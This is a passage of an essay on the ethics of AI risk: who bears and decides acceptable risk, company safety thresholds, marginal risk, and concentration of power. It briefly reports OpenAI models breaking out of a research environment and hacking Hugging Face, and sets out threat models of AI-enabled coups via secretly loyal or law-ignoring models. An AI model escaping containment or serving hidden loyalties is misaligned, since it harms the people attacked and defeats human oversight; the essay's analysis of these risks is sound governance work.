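Real residents, however, know where they live, and the long-run argument works for them only if the burdens fall on different people each time. If the city puts the power plant, the incinerator and the motorway in the same district because land is cheap there, the average citizen becomes safer while the district does worse with every decision. Judging decisions by their total harms and benefits is most defensible when the decisions are frequent and the burdens shift from one group to another.

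### Paying the people who lose

Someone who judges the plant by its total benefits and harms can accept all this and propose that the city pay the district. If the benefits exceed the harms, the winners can compensate the losers and still be better off. Cost-benefit analysts usually rely on a weaker test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, which requires only that such compensation be possible, so the people who live beside the plant may get nothing. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), Hansson objects that mainstream economics lets rich people refuse to give money to a poor person, while risk analysis lets them endanger that person without consent if they gain enough. He exaggerates the contrast, since the Kaldor–Hicks test, which comes from economics, also weighs one person's gains against another's losses.

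If the city does pay, it has to decide whether to pay before or after anyone is harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people live under such paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris, so about ten will be seriously injured. A compensation scheme could give $500,000 to each person hit or $0.50 to everyone at risk. Both cost about $5 million, and before anyone is hit, both have an expected value of 50 cents per person. Yet if the farmer loses an arm to debris, it would be callous to reply that the 50 cents had already compensated for the injury.

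Endörfer uses the example against theories that judge a risk only by people's prospects beforehand. Defenders could answer that people dislike risk and would prefer the $500,000 scheme. Endörfer replies that a large enough payment in advance would overcome this preference, and the injured farmer would still get nothing more. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people live under. This seems right here, because the farmer's neighbours also lose something if they live in fear of debris that never hits them.

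Compensating people after they are harmed requires knowing who the victims are, which is often impossible. Hansson imagines three chemicals that each cause five additional cancers among a thousand people. The first causes a cancer that is otherwise almost unknown, so all five victims can claim compensation. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%, so there will be about fifteen patients and no way to tell which five are ill because of the chemical. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, an increase that statisticians cannot even distinguish from chance. Some harms from AI resemble the leukaemia case. If criminals use a model to help them extort a small firm, the firm will find it hard to prove that the criminals would have failed without the model. Payment also cannot compensate people who have died, so compensation works best for losses that are identifiable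 and mostly financial.

### Weighting gains and losses by income

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. Distributional weights change this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by

*w* = (reference income / person's income)^*η*

where *η* (eta) expresses how quickly an additional dollar loses value as a person's income rises. If *η* is 0, everybody has a weight of 1. If *η* is 1, someone with half the reference income has a weight of 2, and someone with twice the reference income has a weight of 0.5.

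Suppose that a data centre, a building full of servers for training and running AI models, costs local households $12 million in higher electricity bills and brings its owners and customers elsewhere $20 million. The households have incomes of $30,000, the owners and customers have incomes of $120,000, and the reference income is $60,000. With these invented figures, the result depends on *η*:

| *η* | Weight of local households | Weight of owners and customers | Net benefit ($ million) |
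|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 14.1 − 17.0 = −2.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 − 24 = −14 |

The data centre passes the test if *η* is below about 0.37 and fails if it is higher.

The US government briefly encouraged its agencies to try this. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, tells agencies how to analyse regulations in Circular A-4, issued in 2003. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains that a November 2023 revision gave agencies the option of using weights based on the marginal utility of income, the value of one more dollar to a person. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. That same month, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025)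 ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. The 2003 version calls for a description of how effects fall on different groups but does not include these weights.

In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), the economist Joseph Cordes, who had reviewed the draft revision for OMB, wanted agencies to report who gains and who loses, but opposed combining this with efficiency in a single weighted figure. He also thought the evidence for the weights was thin. The plausible assumption that a dollar matters less to a person as they become richer does not establish how much it matters to one person compared with another. He would leave the weighting to decision-makers and the political process.

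This is sensible advice about presentation, but an unweighted total still gives every dollar equal weight. It sets *η* to 0, which also needs a defence. An agency could follow Cordes by publishing the unweighted result and the separate gains and losses, and add the value of *η* at which the answer changes. In the example above, readers would learn that the data centre is worthwhile only if a dollar to its owners and customers matters more than 60% as much as a dollar to the local households.

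Weights based on income cannot settle the choice between the chimneys if everyone in the city earns the same, because all the weights are then 1 and the two designs remain tied. The weights also do not reflect who agreed to the risk or who could leave.

### Who pays for data centres

Data centres impose a large and growing environmental burden. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that worldwide demand from data centres could rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of capacity. It also reports that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though the company had become more efficient and bought more renewable energy.

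All these figures are totals. Schön and colleagues conclude that the environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while a few well-resourced actors receive the benefits, but their evidence for this is less precise. It comes from a literature review and six interviews, which they present as illustrations, and they point out that corporate secrecy makes exact measurement difficult.

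The pattern probably differs by type of burden. Greenhouse gases spread over the whole world, like the smoke from the tall chimney. Noise, heavy use of a local water supply and the cost of new power lines are more like the smoke from the short one. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who decide, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. A technician who lives beside the data centre and works there is exposed but also benefits. A county official who approves it for the tax revenue decides and benefits, and may live too far away to hear it. A household with a higher electricity bill, no job at the site and no say in the decision is only exposed.

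Under Hansson's rule, that last position is unacceptable unless the household gains enough from the wider system. Compensation is more practical here than in most of the earlier examples because much of the loss is money and the people who suffer it are easy to find. The operator could pay for the new power lines itself, although it might then pass the cost on to its customers or workers.

### When everyone faces the harm

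People could gain very unequally from an activity that risks human extinction, even though extinction would kill everybody.

Suppose a company's new AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction and will otherwise create great wealth. If each person's gain is measured as a fraction of the value of the rest of their life, people who care only about their own prospects should accept the risk when their gain is more than about 0.001. Now suppose a tenth of humanity would gain 0.02 each and everyone else would gain nothing. The average gain would be 0.002, so humanity's total gain would be about twice its total expected loss. But nine people in ten would face a 1-in-1,000 chance of death for no benefit. They would have reason to object even if they agreed with the company about how likely extinction is and how bad it would be.

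The inequality need not depend on wealth. A dying patient whose only hope is a cure the system might discover could reasonably accept a much higher risk than a healthy child, who has decades of life to lose.

Extinction would be terrible for the living and for all the generations that would never exist. A 10% risk of it with equal profits is far worse than a one-in-a-billion risk with unequal ones, and no scheme for sharing profits would make a reckless gamble acceptable. One objection is that the division of profits is therefore trivial, but it still bears on whether the people who take a risk may impose it on others. Future generations make that harder to judge, because they would inherit the benefits if the gamble succeeded and never exist if it failed. Utilitarians who count possible future lives will give them enormous weight, while a contractualist who extended Zameska's argument to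 them would put people who certainly exist first.

Extinction also weakens two of the earlier replies to Hansson. The long-run argument for totals depends on good and bad luck evening out over many decisions, and Hansson notes that a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life would not even out over any number of decisions. A utilitarian can still use Harsanyi's argument, which does not depend on repetition. Compensation after the event would be impossible because nobody would be left to pay or receive it, so people would have to get their share in advance. Endörfer found advance payment callous for the injured farmer, but the farmer could have had $500,000 instead, an alternative that extinction rules out.

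Suppose the company gives everyone on earth an equal stake in advance, worth 0.002 of the value of the rest of their life. The benefit to each person now outweighs the risk to them, and the distribution of harm and benefit is hard to fault. In Hansson's terms, everyone is exposed and everyone benefits, but only a handful of directors decide. Someone could still object to the directors deciding alone, as a patient can object to a successful operation that a surgeon performed without asking.

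## Who has the right to decide how much risk is acceptable

The directors would still have needed a right to take the risk even if the system did exactly what they designed it to do.

Philosophers and political scientists discuss this right under the name of legitimacy, which has two senses. An authority is legitimate in the normative sense if it is rightful, and in the sociological sense if the people subject to it believe it is rightful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the sociological sense and cites research from China in which respondents regarded policies as more legitimate when the government had put them into legal form, even when the policy was online censorship and the law came without guaranteed rights or independent courts. The respondents' belief does not make the censorship rightful, though it may make it easier to enforce.

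Abiri's main claim is that performing well is not enough to win public acceptance. Social media platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, and the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. The example gives the claim some support, but many people also thought the platforms were doing harm, so it is hard to tell how much the public objected to the firms' authority and how much to the results.

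Legitimacy is more clearly distinct from alignment. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the right objectives, which in practice are usually the ones its developer intends. Even complete success would not give the developer the right to choose those objectives for everyone the model affects.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave one account of where such a right could come from. He argued that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a shopper is more likely to avoid contaminated meat by obeying a food inspector's recall than by smelling the meat. Raz added that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself, so even an excellent matchmaker has no authority to order anyone to marry.

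David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than others does not by itself give someone the right to rule them, and he called assuming that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". In his view, a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view among them, and reasonable people disagree about who the wisest are. They can more easily agree on a fair procedure that also tends to produce good decisions.

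Neither account gives an AI company automatic authority over the hospitals that its model might endanger. The company knows the model better than the hospitals do, but on Raz's account, a hospital should defer only if the company gives the hospital's losses the weight that the hospital has reason to give them. A company that wants to launch next week may not do that. On Estlund's account, the company would also need a procedure that the hospitals could reasonably accept. Raz could grant authority to a competent and impartial body that nobody elected, while Estlund would still ask whether it was put in charge through such a procedure.

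### Limits for reactors and limits for models

Britain faced this question over nuclear power in the 1980s. Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. It did so in 1988, invited comments, and later extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). If a plant exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. Below 1 in a million a year, it is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

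These limits apply to each person's risk, so whether a design meets them depends on how its risk is distributed. Suppose the power plant with two possible chimneys takes 50 years to cause its ten deaths. With the short chimney, each resident of the district faces a risk of about 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the upper limit. With the tall one, everyone faces a risk of about 1 in 5 million, well below the lower limit. A British regulator would reject the first design and accept the second, although both cause ten deaths. The executive also set a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the chance of an accident that could kill 50 or more people at once.

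Nobody with comparable authority has set such limits for frontier AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union announced that they would define thresholds too, before the next summit in France (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That summit took place in February 2025, and eleven months later there was still no authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

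The limits in use are therefore mostly the companies' own. They are usually capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording on cyberattacks. The table adds the British limit and a weapons threshold from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Who set the limit | What crosses it | Baseline for comparison | Probability of harm |
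|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear regulator | A risk of death to one member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year | None, since the plant's whole risk counts | Stated |
| OpenAI ("high" cyber capability) | A model that removes the bottlenecks now limiting the scale of cyberattacks | Not specified | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind (cyber) | A model that helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Not stated |
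| Anthropic (novel chemical or biological weapons) | A model that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | For example, a world with only the best models of 2023 | Not stated |

Companies have good reason to use capability thresholds, because they can test what a model does before releasing it, whereas estimates of the risk of rare or novel disasters may, as Raman and colleagues warn, give only a very broad range. But a capability threshold stands in for a level of tolerable risk that the companies have not stated. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

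The companies can also rewrite their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document on its legal duties. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped a cyber category. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic had never settled a threshold for that category. Version 3.4 of the new policy, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

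Under that version, the chief executive and one designated officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. In November 2026 Anthropic had to interpret its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November stating that Anthropic had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before stated that its newest model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both can be true, as Zinner notes, but the company wrote the threshold, gathered the evidence and decided what the evidence meant.

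### Marginal risk

A company can also defend a release by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk that would exist anyway. To calculate this, someone has to decide what "anyway" includes. Anterola and colleagues start from the expected yearly harm of one kind of attack:

*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm in the baseline, added up over all kinds of attack.

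In an example with invented figures, criminals without generative AI would make 1,000 attempts a year to extort hospitals. If 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $20 million. With the models already on the market, they make 1,400 attempts and 3% succeed, so the expected harm is $42 million. If one more company releases its model, attempts rise to 1,500 at the same success rate, and the expected harm rises to $45 million. That is $3 million more than with today's models and $25 million more than without generative AI. If the limit is an increase of $10 million, the release is within it when compared with today's market, but exceeds it when compared with a world without generative AI.

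The first baseline also moves, so ten companies could release models one after another, each adding $3 million a year and staying within the limit, and together add $30 million a year. With a fixed baseline, such as Anthropic's world of 2023 models, the increases would accumulate until a company crossed the limit.

Anthropic still gives a serious reason for considering marginal risk. If one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier, so the world may become less safe. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current policy doesn't include that promise, but it requires the board and a separate trust to approve any decision in which marginal risk is a major factor. The company also promises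 to acknowledge when the absolute risk from its models is significant.

A single company can reasonably calculate the difference made by its own choice, because it cannot choose for its rivals. A government that can bind all ten companies can prevent the whole $30 million, so it should compare the ten releases with a world in which none of them happens. The right baseline depends on what the decision-maker controls, so a company that correctly reports a small marginal risk has not shown that a government should accept the total.

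### Who the developers consulted

The most detailed grading of the companies' policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025), scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is avoidable.

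Companies' scores for deciding how much risk to tolerate were among the worst. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows general standards in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses anything. Stelling and colleagues found no company that documented a process for setting these criteria. Almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to tolerate. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to relevant research and to information shared in industry forums.

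These grades assess only companies' written policies. A company may consult people without recording it, or break a written promise. The graders also used a standard that one of them had helped to write, and their organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to the policy of the Emirati company G42, which came third. They disclose both facts and publish their reasons for every score. It also takes little judgement to see that a policy never mentions asking the public.

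The grading covers a policy that Anthropic has since replaced. The new policy adds outside reviewers, who publish comments on the company's risk reports but cannot stop a release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, judges that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate.

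Many specialists also think limits from outside would help. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. One was a set of red lines, chosen by a third party, that would immediately halt the development or release of any model that crossed them. Depending on the type of risk, between 51% and 78% agreed that this would effectively reduce it, and 97% thought it technically feasible. However, respondents were told to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, and only about 8% of them worked in industry. Their answers also concern whether red lines would work, which is a separate question from who has the right to draw them.

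*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that society never agreed how much risk from AI to accept, and that AI companies and AI safety organisations have decided for it, citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks. The paper contrasts this with the position of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that putting technical experts in charge of the decision is a sign of autocracy.

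The grading supports their description of who decides, but their account of how this came about is less complete, because governments at Seoul accepted the companies' promise to write thresholds and then failed to agree on thresholds of their own. Starr's division of labour is also too neat, since testers have to make value judgements while measuring. Starr himself proposed an upper limit for nuclear power, about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. An expert can propose a limit without taking anyone's authority if an accountable body then decides whether to adopt it. This argument depends little on whether the existential risks are speculative, since the people who might die have even more reason to want a say if the risks are real.

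That last thought relies on the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, which is too broad. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a woman's choice of husband deeply affects the suitors she turns down, and nobody thinks they should get a vote. The principle is more plausible for decisions that expose people to a danger they have, on Hansson's account, a prima facie right to be free of. Even this narrower version faces three serious objections.

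### Experts know more

Few people can interpret the results of a test in which a model attacks a practice network, and many misjudge small probabilities. Voters might forbid a useful model because of one frightening news story, or permit a dangerous one because nothing has gone wrong yet. Raz argues that people should defer to experts if they would do better by doing so.

This is a good argument for letting experts estimate a risk and judge whether a particular model has crossed a limit, but a much weaker one for letting them choose the limit. The assessors for the hospitals and the security firm agreed on the probability and still gave opposite advice. They could not have learned how to weigh a closed emergency ward against a delayed product by studying the model further. The hospitals' technicians also know things that the model's developer does not, such as which machines they cannot update.

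Under Britain's nuclear scheme, roughly speaking, engineers calculate the risk from a reactor, and a public body answerable to ministers and Parliament sets the limits. This division is imperfect because someone outside the laboratory still has to examine the assumptions behind the estimate. People who misunderstand a limit may also choose one that protects them badly. That is a reason to give the public good information and let elected representatives, or a body they have appointed, set the thresholds instead of holding a referendum on each one.

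### Decisions cannot wait

AI companies assess risks and revise their policies faster than any parliament acts. In August 2026, OpenAI tested a forthcoming model called Astra. Within days it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its two levels, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July.

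But people can have their say before the emergency. A town settles its fire brigade's powers and budget in advance, so the brigade can respond to a fire without waiting for a vote. A legislature could likewise set a tolerable level of risk and authorise an official to halt a release overnight, subject to later review. Abiri suggests scheduling dates for amending the rules and creating a petition procedure that requires the authorities to respond to proposed changes.

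Advance rules work less well for dangers that nobody foresaw. In those cases, an official would have to act first and let the public judge afterwards. This is easier to accept for a temporary halt than for a release, because the public can later end a halt but cannot recall a model whose files people have already copied. Halting has drawbacks too, especially if defenders needed the model. Still, the need for speed is a better argument for letting public officials stop a release quickly than for letting private developers go ahead with one.

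Companies also have some control over the pace. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November 2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. One company's pause does not make its rivals wait, so making time for public decisions may require rules that bind them all.

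### Publics disagree across borders

An attacker in one country can use a model from a second to shut down a hospital in a third, and people in the three countries may want different limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that American and Chinese AI experts would give many contradictory answers if surveyed now, although their beliefs should converge as the risks become more apparent. Ordinary citizens may well disagree even more. Giving every country a veto would let the most cautious one decide for the world, but if each country set its own limit, the cautious ones would still be exposed to risks from the most permissive.

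The principle can hold even when people disagree. Citizens of one country disagree about taxes but still have a fair way to settle the matter, while people in different countries lack a shared procedure. Abiri proposes that national or local institutions write a basic set of rules and that other jurisdictions add their own layers, because people in different political communities rarely recognise a single global settlement. This suits matters that can differ from place to place, such as how a model answers questions about an election, but it does little against an attacker, who can use the model wherever the rules are weakest.

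The common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose is more promising for dangers that cross borders. Every developer would have to meet the same minimum, measured in the same way, but could adopt stricter limits. Governments would have to negotiate the minimum, and those that host the leading developers would have the most bargaining power. People elsewhere would get a say through their governments, but a smaller one than their exposure to the risk justifies.

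The objection also counts against the present arrangement. If American voters have no right to decide how much risk Kenyans should bear, the executives of an American company, whom neither country elected, have an even weaker claim.

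## Power as a cause of risk and as a result of regulation

A company can have the power to set a limit on risk without any right to do so. Power is the ability to get one's way. Political scientists usually distinguish three forms of it, and AI policy has examples of each.

The most visible form of power is winning an open decision. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A researcher can find out who has this kind of power by listing the decisions on which people openly disagreed and seeing who prevailed. For example, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the company's models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 worldwide, as *Open Platforms Beat Power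 Plays* describes.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that Dahl's method misses conflicts that never reach a decision. A group also has power if it can keep matters that threaten it off the agenda. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that six months earlier most of the AI industry was still pushing for preemption of all state regulation, with no apparent federal replacement. Congress would have to pass such a law in an open vote, but the law would then prevent state legislatures from voting on the matter. Amodei was describing competitors, so his account needs checking. An issue can also be missing from an agenda because few people care about it. To prove that someone used this form of power, a researcher has to find people with a grievance and show who kept it from a hearing.

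Steven Lukes added a third form of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), shaping what people want so that they never object. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker urged Amodei to present AI more positively, because public hostility was feeding opposition to data centres (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). If advertising made the neighbours of a planned data centre want it, the owner would never need to outvote them. Amodei doubted that more positive messaging would work. He wrote that people distrust companies and governments for reasons that go back decades, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (reproduced in Willison 2026).

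Lukes's form of power is the hardest to prove, because true information also changes what people want. Amodei's warnings may make people want regulation, but if the warnings are accurate, he has informed them, not manipulated them. Lukes's test is what people would prefer if they could judge freely. For a data centre, someone could at least show the neighbours the expected noise and electricity bills and ask them again what they want.

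### Competition as a cause of accidents

Power can make AI accidents more likely, it can itself be the harm, and it can build up as a side effect of a safety measure.

Accidents become more likely when a careful company loses ground to a careless one. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and each can spend three more months testing. In this invented example, the market is worth 100. The companies split it equally if they make the same choice, but if only one of them tests, the other releases first and takes 80. Each company that skips the tests adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident. An accident would cost each company 200, whoever caused it, because customers would stop trusting both. One company can then expect these results:

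| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| **Company skips the tests** | 80 − 10 = 70 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and end up with 30 each when they could have had 50 each, even though both know exactly how large the risk is.

Outsiders' lack of power can be one of the causes of an accident. Suppose the accident would also cost hospitals and other outsiders 1,000. If they can't make anyone pay, their loss does not appear in the table. If a court would make the company that caused the accident pay, skipping the tests would cost that company another 50 on average. Testing would then be the better choice in both columns, by 50 to 20 in one and 10 to −20 in the other.

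Some of the people in the race describe it similarly. Willison (2026) quotes a letter from Amodei and others that asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison explains that the signatories worried about intense competition combined with AI that speeds up AI research. A company might hope to get far enough ahead that it can stop and work on safety. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) attributes this plan to Anthropic and objects that the company's lead will probably be less than a month.

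However, competition does not determine everything a company does. After OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. According to Kahn, some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. These pauses fit the table only if the accident changed the company's estimate of the costs.

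### Concentrated power as the harm

Power can also do harm when every AI system works as its owner intends. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought point out that anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed the help of many others. Soldiers must fight and officials must carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems can do this work, a small group no longer needs the consent of soldiers and officials.

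Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the government later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. No one has yet carried out a coup in any of these ways, so the argument rests on the history of coups and on a forecast that AI will be able to replace the people who could refuse to take part.

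Gradual disempowerment, a term Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a loss of human influence that can happen without anyone planning it. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Replacing a person in one of these roles with an AI system may save money and harm hardly anyone, but that person loses some of their ability to withhold labour or taxes. Even if people keep the vote, governments may have less reason to listen to them. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens, which gives the argument some support.

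*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already hold power in their own right, because they screen job applicants and decide who gets a loan with little human involvement. It proposes treating such systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. This seems premature for a loan model, since a bank that dislikes the model's decisions can replace it. Calling the model an actor would be more accurate if the bank no longer had anyone who could assess loan applications or notice a bad decision.

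Whether one company or government could outgrow all the others depends mainly on speed, according to *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*. Rivals usually unite against a common threat, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany, but they need time to recognise it and overcome their differences. An actor reaches "escape velocity" if its power becomes self-sustaining before rivals can respond. AI might help it by replacing workers, whom a large company otherwise has to hire and manage. According to a reply to the post, copies of one company's AI may also coordinate better with each other than with a rival's, which would remove another limit on the size of organisations.

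The post proposes growth in yearly revenue as one measure to watch, and notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in the five months to May, or about 39% a month. According to Kahn, it had reached $65 billion by mid-August, which is roughly 11% a month. Revenue would still more than triple in a year at that rate, but growth had slowed considerably. Revenue is in any case a poor measure of whether anyone could restrain the company, since the Commerce Department had shut down its best public model with a single order.

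### Power as a side effect of safety

In the earlier example of a model that can attack computer networks, the best choice for both assessors was to recommend releasing it to vetted defenders first. But someone has to draw up the list. A hospital on the list can find and repair the flaws in its network, while a small security firm left off it may lose customers to a competitor with access. Whoever keeps the list gains power over both, even if they only wanted to stop criminals.

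*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes a broader version of this argument. People with full access to a powerful model can do much more with it than people using a restricted service, so rules that limit access leave the companies with an advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to supervise them. After the release of Mythos, Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that export controls and restricted releases could strengthen a few companies and US agencies. It also warned that these measures could draw money and attention away from repairing the weak systems that make attacks so damaging.

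A measure can be right despite this side effect. If restricting a model for two months lets hospitals repair their systems, that benefit may easily outweigh the temporary advantage for the firms on the list. The same restriction would be much harder to defend if it had no end date and the company chose its own customers. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that keeping powerful systems from bad actors is critical and asks that the distribution of power count as well. In practice, that means assessing both together.

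### Baker and Amodei

A public argument in August 2026 brought these worries together. Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it. Baker thanked Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, for the correction, but maintained that serious people believed the story because it matched Amodei's public messaging.

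According to TechFeed's summary, Baker then said that if AI is dangerous, people can either treat it as too dangerous to distribute and concentrate it among a few companies and politicians, or treat it as too dangerous to centralize and spread it as widely as possible. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, attributed the first view to Amodei and the second to his own side.

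Amodei called this "a false choice". He had already opposed a ban on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wanted narrower measures, such as tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to authoritarian governments. So "too dangerous to distribute" is closer to his opponents' view of him than to his stated policy.

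Baker's side relies on three premises:

- Concentrated power rarely stays benevolent. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the same point in a newspaper article that Reece (2026) quotes.
- Wide access makes society safer, because defenders can use the same models as attackers.
- Markets will spread the power of AI unless regulation stops them. Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve an industry at the public's expense.

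Amodei disputes the last two claims. He argues that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power and data. Open-weight models do little to prevent this, since a firm with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model. He thinks fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also notes that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

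Much of the disagreement is about facts, and future evidence could favour either side:

| Question | Evidence for spreading AI widely | Evidence for tighter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains more from open models? | After a release, defenders repair flaws faster than criminals exploit them | Successful attacks rise, and victims could not have used the model in time |
| Do markets spread power? | Profits move from the leading labs to firms that adapt or use models | The leading labs' share of revenue and computing power grows even where there are few rules |
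| Do safety rules concentrate power? | Small developers close or sell out when a rule takes effect | Exempt developers catch up while the largest ones slow down |

*No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left*, by the MIT economist Catalini, makes the best case that markets will spread power. Catalini argues that the profits from a new technology usually go to whoever owns the scarce things that people need in order to use it. American railway companies earned an estimated private return of 3.5% in 1890, while the return to society was 48%. Much of the benefit went to landowners, manufacturers and shippers. Catalini expects something similar from AI, because companies will combine their own valuable data with open models. Chips are a bottleneck, as Amodei says, but high prices will attract new suppliers.

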